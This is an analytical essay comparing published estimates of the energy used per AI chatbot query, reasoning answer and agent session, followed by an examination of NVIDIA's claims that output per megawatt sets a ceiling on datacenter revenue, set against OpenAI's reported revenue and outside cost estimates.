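The widely circulated figure of 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query goes back to estimates from 2023. In *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023), de Vries used an estimate that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers of eight A100s each to run ChatGPT. Running around the clock at 6.5 kilowatts each, the servers would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, or 2.9 watt-hours for each of 195 million daily requests. Nobody outside OpenAI knew the number of servers, and the calculation assumes they all draw full power all day.

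*How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one answer uses about 0.3 watt-hours. It assumes that GPT-4o has 100 billion active parameters and writes 500 tokens. At two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the answer takes 100 trillion operations. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed does this in about a second and draws about 1,050 watts, including its share of the power used by the server and the building. That comes to 0.29 watt-hours for the answer, or about 2 joules per token. Most of these inputs are guesses, and the estimate is proportional to the length of the reply.

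In a 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average query uses 0.34 watt-hours. He did not explain what the number covers or how the company arrived at it. It is close to Epoch's figure, but without a method, readers can't tell whether it confirms that figure or matches it by chance.

Unlike other providers, Google has published a measurement from a running service. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours, counting the AI chips, the rest of the server, cooling and idle machines held in reserve. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that has collected these estimates, notes that Google's figure for the chips alone is 0.10 watt-hours, so including everything else raises the result by a factor of 2.4. Outsiders can't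 repeat the measurement. Because it is a median, it also gives little information about the long reasoning answers at the top of the range, which may account for much of the total.

Google also claims that its energy per prompt fell 33-fold within a year, according to Ars Technica's *Google says it dropped the energy cost of AI queries by 33x* (2025). That implies about 8 watt-hours per prompt a year earlier, more than de Vries's supposedly high estimate for ChatGPT. New chips alone can't explain a fall that large, and the median would also change if users asked different things or a different model answered them.

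In 2026, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft published a modelled estimate in *Joule*, titled *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. They argue that public estimates often overlook how efficiently large services run. They start from the token throughput of an H100 server, then allow for how busy the GPUs are and for PUE. IntuitionLabs reports their median estimates as 0.31 watt-hours for a typical chat exchange and 3.91 watt-hours for a reasoning-style answer.

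| Estimate | Wh per query | Boundary | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, ChatGPT, 2023 | 2.9 | Servers | Estimated fleet, divided by requests |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4o, 2025 | 0.3 | Server and facility | Calculation |
| Altman, ChatGPT, 2025 | 0.34 | Not stated | Company figure, no method |
| Google, median Gemini prompt, 2025 | 0.24 | Server, idle machines, cooling | Measured |
| Google, chips only, 2025 | 0.10 | Active chips | Measured |
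| Oviedo and colleagues, 2026 | 0.31 | Server and facility | Model based on throughput |

The agreement around 0.3 is weaker evidence than it looks, since the entries refer to different models and only Google's are measurements with a published method. Other outsiders have tried to estimate energy use from how fast commercial models respond. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) does this for 30 models, inferring the hardware statistically from public data on each company's response speeds. But the number of other users sharing the batch can't be determined from response speed, and that number alone can change energy per token several-fold.

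### Longer answers

Energy per answer is energy per token times the number of tokens, and reasoning models raise both. Qwen 3 32B can answer with or without reasoning, which allowed Chung and colleagues to compare the two on one model and one B200:

| | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Joules per token at a batch of 128 | 0.209 | 0.312 |
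| Joules per token at the largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Joules per answer | 95 | 2,192 |
| Watt-hours per answer | 0.03 | 0.61 |

The reasoning answer uses 23 times as much energy because it has 11 times as many tokens and each token uses about twice as much energy. Reading longer KV caches raises the energy per token by half, even at the same batch size. The caches also take up memory, so the batch has to shrink from 512 to 128, which adds roughly another 40 per cent. Across all the models in the study, the energy ratio averaged 25.

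The chat reply used much less energy than Google's 0.24 watt-hours. Counting the whole facility would raise it only to about 0.04 or 0.05 watt-hours. The rest of the difference is presumably because Qwen is a fairly small model and Chung and colleagues ran it at its most efficient setting, with a full batch and no idle machines.

Energy per token can also fall while energy per answer rises. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, treat the GPU energy of a batch as a fixed part plus a part that grows with each output token:

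energy of the batch = fixed energy + output tokens per request × energy per decode step

The fixed part of the energy goes mostly to prefill and setup. In one test, a small Llama model on an H200 processed 16 requests of about 4,000 input tokens each. When the output rose from 10 tokens per request to 512, energy per output token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, but the energy for the whole batch rose from 1,190 joules to 5,930.

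Solving the equation for those two runs gives about 69 joules of fixed energy per request and 0.6 joules for each output token. With ten output tokens, nearly all the energy goes to reading the input. With 512, the same 69 joules are spread over more tokens, so the average energy per token falls about tenfold, even though the request uses five times as much energy.

New hardware can also lower the energy per token while the energy per answer rises. If a B200 produces 1.5 times as many tokens per joule as the hardware it replaces, but its owner switches from chat replies to reasoning answers that need 23 times as much energy on the same hardware, each answer still takes about 15 times as much energy as before. In Huang's wedding-seating demonstration, the number of tokens rose about 18-fold, so energy per token would have had to fall by the same factor to keep the energy per answer constant.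 A user might still consider a better answer worth the energy.

Vellaisamy and colleagues tested this trade-off by capping three reasoning models at 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens on sets of mathematics and science questions. The cap that gave the most accuracy per joule varied by model and question set, and did not always give the highest accuracy.

### Agents

An agent calls a model many times for one task, usually sending everything that has happened so far with each call. In the recorded sessions behind MLPerf Endpoints, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, according to NVIDIA. Even with caching, decode has to read the stored data for the whole context to generate each new token, so a token late in a session should use considerably more energy than one near the start.

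Benchmarks for agents mostly report how many agents can run at once. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, leads its AA-AgentPerf results with the number of simultaneous agents per megawatt of measured power, within set limits on speed and waiting time. The counts Wccftech reported work out to 16 watts per agent on the GB300 and 385 on the H200. In NVIDIA's Endpoints run with the much larger Kimi K3 model, each simultaneous request took up 99 watts of provisioned power on Rubin and 1,250 on the GB300.

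Energy per task depends on how long an agent runs as well as its power draw, so at the same wattage, an agent that works for ten minutes uses ten times as much energy as one that finishes in one minute. Simon Couch, a heavy user of the coding agent Claude Code, roughly estimated that a day's usage took as much electricity as 4,400 typical queries, or about one dishwasher run (cited in Willison, 2026). At 0.3 watt-hours per query, that is 1.3 kilowatt-hours. The estimate is no more reliable than the per-query figure behind it, but even if that figure were ten times too high, the day's coding would still use as much electricity as 440 chatbot questions at 0.3 watt-hours each.

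## Does output per megawatt set a ceiling on a datacenter's revenue?

Huang's argument starts from the grid connection. "A one gigawatt factory will never become two," he told the GTC audience in March 2026, according to the transcript from NVIDIA (2026). A site that sells tokens can sell only as many as its power allows, so an operator who can't get more power has to get more tokens from each megawatt, or charge more for them. As a formula:

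revenue = megawatts × tokens per second per megawatt × price per token × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the site's capacity that customers pay for, and it can't exceed 1. So at a given price, output per megawatt sets a ceiling on revenue. The argument is weaker if the price falls when output rises, or if the operator runs out of chips or customers before running out of power.

### The $10 example

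At GTC 2025, Huang applied a price of $10 per million tokens to the two ends of the Hopper curve. In large batches, a megawatt produces 2.5 million tokens per second, which earns $25 a second, or about $790 million a year. At the fast end, it produces 100,000 tokens per second, which earns $1 a second, or about $32 million a year. But according to *NVIDIA at GTC 2025*, Huang gave the figures on stage as $25,000,000 and $250,000 a second. Lockwood noticed the error and redid the calculation for Hopper and GB200 NVL72 at the same user speed. Per megawatt, Hopper came to over $500 million a year and GB200 NVL72 to over $2.5 billion.

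Even with the arithmetic corrected, the $790 million is unrealistic because it assumes slow tokens sell for $10 per million. Huang said that price probably belonged at the fast end, and asked the audience to pretend it applied to the slow end too. Customers who wait a long time for their tokens will pay less. If the slow tokens sold for 40 cents per million, both ends of the curve would earn $1 a second.

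### Four price tiers

In the 2026 keynote, Huang dealt with this by giving each speed its own price. He described a free tier, then tiers at $3, $6 and $45 per million tokens, and perhaps one day a $150 tier. He said that if a gigawatt site gives a quarter of its power to each of four tiers, its total revenue is five times as high with Rubin as with Blackwell. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) puts annual revenue per gigawatt at $30 billion for Blackwell and $150 billion for Rubin.

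The fivefold gain depends heavily on the expensive tiers. Huang put Rubin's throughput gain at tenfold in the most valuable tier. If the gain were twofold in the others, the most valuable tier would have to bring in about three eighths of Blackwell's revenue for the overall gain to reach fivefold. If nobody bought that tier's tokens, the overall gain would be only twofold. The free tier earns nothing directly, however much its throughput improves.

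The equal split also suggests that demand is limited. If power were the only constraint, an operator would give all of it to the tier that earned the most per megawatt. Giving that tier only a quarter makes sense if there aren't enough buyers for more, or if free users later become paying ones, which is Huang's reason for having a free tier. Huang imagined a researcher using 50 million tokens a day at $150 per million, which comes to $7,500 a day, and treated that cost as trivial for a research team.

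NVIDIA adds Groq processors for the fastest tier. Huang recommended them for about a quarter of a site that does a lot of coding work, and Rubin alone for a site that mostly needs high throughput. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims ten times the revenue for the combination on very large models with long contexts. Lockwood objects that a per-watt calculation leaves out the price of a second kind of accelerator, and that much of each Groq rack would sit idle when serving mixture-of-experts models. He guesses that neither effect is very large, because Groq's chips have no costly high-bandwidth memory and the racks draw little power.

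### What the calculation leaves out

Lockwood's broader objection is that revenue per gigawatt leaves out what the gigawatt costs. Extrapolating from a Microsoft project, he estimates that a one-gigawatt Blackwell site costs about $10 billion to build, which is probably much too low. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical up-front cost at $38 billion, including servers, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate the site. Even $30 billion of revenue in the first year wouldn't cover that up-front cost.

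Lockwood also points out that the calculation assumes full utilisation all year. A half-used site earns half the revenue but still has to pay for all its hardware. The revenue may also fall over time. He cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time falls 70 to 80 per cent in two years, which makes every month of delay in deployment expensive. As evidence of a year-long delay, he notes that Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024, while OpenAI released its first model trained partly on such racks in December 2025. This gap is a poor guide to delays in inference, because a new rack can serve existing models long before anyone finishes training a new model on it.

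NVIDIA disputes the point about depreciation. *Nvidia links AI factory economics to inference and efficiency* (Gayton, 2026) quotes NVIDIA vice president Ian Buck calling these assets "appreciating" and "revenue-generating". Huang said cloud rental prices for Ampere, the generation before Hopper, were rising six years after it shipped. Rising rents during a shortage show that old chips can still earn money, but those rents could fall quickly once the shortage ends.

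Huang argues that an empty gigawatt site already costs about $40 billion over 15 years, so a chip with the wrong architecture isn't cheap enough "even if it's free". His figure looks high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a full site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with only $14 billion of that going to things other than IT hardware.

The principle still holds with the lower figure, but only for chips that are far behind in output per megawatt. Epoch AI attributes 60 per cent of a site's total cost of ownership to servers. Free chips would remove that cost, so they would produce cheaper tokens than the chips they replaced if they delivered more than 40 per cent of the output per megawatt. At Lockwood's ratio of 4.6 between the GB200 NVL72 and the H100, free H100s would deliver only 22 per cent, so their tokens would cost more. At the median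 ratio of 1.5 that Chung and colleagues measured between the B200 and the H100, they would deliver 67 per cent, and their tokens would cost much less.

### Cost per GPU-hour and per token

Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a GPU costs an operator $1.84 an hour for the GB200, $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. A Rubin GPU therefore has to produce 1.9 times as many tokens as a GB200 to match its cost per token. It produces more than that at every speed, so its tokens are cheaper.

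NVIDIA doesn't seem to have kept most of Rubin's gain in output per watt for itself, as Lockwood suggested in 2026 that it might by charging close to five times as much per watt as for Blackwell. At its largest lead over the GB300, Rubin produced 5.4 times as much output per megawatt and about 5 times as much per dollar, which implies that a megawatt of Rubin costs only about 8 per cent more to own and run.

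At 350 tokens per second per user, Rubin's cost is $4.18 per million output tokens. Dividing $3.57 per GPU-hour by that cost gives about 850,000 tokens per GPU per hour, or 237 per second, so serving each user takes about one and a half GPUs. Multiplying the $4.18 by Rubin's output per megawatt at that speed gives a cost of about $9.3 million per megawatt per year. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* gives a similar figure of $8.5 million for GB200s.

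NVIDIA's chart shows $150 billion per gigawatt, or $150 million per megawatt, which is about 16 times Rubin's cost. Competitors would have a strong incentive to undercut an operator with margins that high.

### If every operator's output rises

If only one operator can get ten times as many tokens from the same power, it can sell them all at close to the market price and earn nearly ten times as much. Once other operators have the same hardware, they compete on price. If the price per token also falls tenfold, revenue per megawatt returns to its original level, and customers get ten times as many tokens for their money.

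How far the price falls depends on demand. Suppose that halving the price makes customers want four times as many tokens. A tenfold rise in output would then lower the price by a factor of only about 3.2, and revenue per megawatt would rise by the same factor. If halving the price less than doubles the number of tokens customers want, revenue per megawatt falls as output rises.

Prices have fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year. The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches the score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. But estimates vary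 with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

If an operator raised output per megawatt tenfold in a year while the price fell 13-fold, revenue per megawatt would drop by almost a quarter. The actual drop would be smaller, because part of the 13-fold fall comes from smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones, and an operator who switches to a smaller model also gets more tokens per megawatt. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmark costs are an imperfect proxy for market prices. Still, the steep early fall suggests that operators need to keep offering newer models to sustain a price like $45. Those models are often larger or write longer answers, which offsets some of the gain from better chips.

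### Claimed and reported revenue

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports the company's computing capacity and annualised revenue as 0.2 gigawatts and $2 billion in 2023, 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion in 2024, and about 1.9 gigawatts and over $20 billion in 2025. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in each year.

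| Basis | Dollars per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|
| GTC 2025 example, Hopper in large batches | 790 billion |
| GTC 2025 example, Hopper at the fast end | 32 billion |
| GTC 2026 chart, Blackwell | 30 billion |
| GTC 2026 chart, Rubin | 150 billion |
| OpenAI's reported revenue, 2023 to 2025 | About 10 billion |
| Epoch AI's estimated cost of a GB200 site | 8.5 billion |

The comparison is unfair to NVIDIA in some ways. OpenAI uses part of its capacity for training and research, which earn nothing directly, and it serves many free users. If only a third of its capacity served paying customers, that third would earn about $30 billion per gigawatt, the same as the Blackwell figure.

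Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, says that revenue "directly tracks available compute", and the figures are consistent with this, since revenue per gigawatt hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. But chips and serving software both improved over that period, so output per megawatt should have risen considerably. Lower prices, longer answers and free use may have absorbed the gains. Three data points are too few to confirm this, especially as the share of capacity used for training may also have changed. They also don't show that more capacity causes more revenue, since OpenAI uses its revenue to pay for more capacity.

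### When power is the limit

Huang is right that output per megawatt limits sales at a full site with new chips on order and customers waiting. Across the industry, though, the power supply keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity of a single datacenter has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. How much further supply can grow depends heavily on location. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be around 25 per cent of generating capacity in Japan and 90 per cent in the UK, and the US and China will probably find it easier to meet AI's demand.

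Chips are scarce as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes in November 2026 that demand for them continues to outstrip supply, and Huang said in March that "you couldn't find a GPU if you tried". Rising rents for Ampere chips also suggest a shortage. At a site short of power, the owner of an old chip should want to replace it, because a new one could produce many times as many tokens from the same electricity. If people will pay more to rent the old chip, either they can't get enough new ones or the site has power to spare.

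An operator short of chips should compare tokens per GPU, and one short of money should compare tokens per dollar. At ordinary speeds, Rubin leads the GB300 by about 2 times per megawatt, 2.8 times per GPU and 1.9 times per dollar, so it is the better choice on all three measures. If one of the options were a cheap chip that uses a lot of power, the better choice could depend on the measure.

Demand can run short too. Friar writes that "at times, capacity leads usage", and at other times usage leads capacity. When capacity exceeds demand, more output per megawatt brings in no extra revenue unless lower prices attract more customers.

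### Fitting more GPUs into the same supply

The number of GPUs can vary even at a site with a fixed power supply. NVIDIA gives the example of a 100-megawatt site where cooling and other overheads use 20 megawatts, losses in the racks use 10, and failures, restarts and saving progress use another 10. That leaves 60 megawatts for AI work. Operators also reserve enough power for every rack to reach its peak at once, which rarely happens. NVIDIA's DSX MaxLPS software monitors how much power each rack draws and reallocates its unused reserve to other racks.

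In NVIDIA's inference tests, this cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts and for a Rubin rack from 136 to 101, without reducing throughput. The same supply could then power 39 per cent more GB200 racks or 35 per cent more Rubin racks. NVIDIA's advertised 40 per cent is a projection for operators who also plan a Rubin site around the system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) reports a figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each. The costs from Ibarra and colleagues imply about 3.4 kilowatts each without the software, which is consistent with fitting about a third more GPUs into the same power.

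The power-allocation software is still a preview, and NVIDIA advises against using it in production outside authorised collaborations. The gain also depends on the workload. Training keeps racks closer to their peak power, so a site that starts with a lot of training can hold fewer racks.

Fitting in 35 per cent more racks would raise the revenue ceiling by 35 per cent at constant prices, but the operator still has to buy the racks. If servers make up 60 per cent of the site's cost and other costs stay the same, total cost rises by 21 per cent and the cost per token falls by only about 10 per cent. An operator who can't get more chips gains nothing from the freed power until they arrive.
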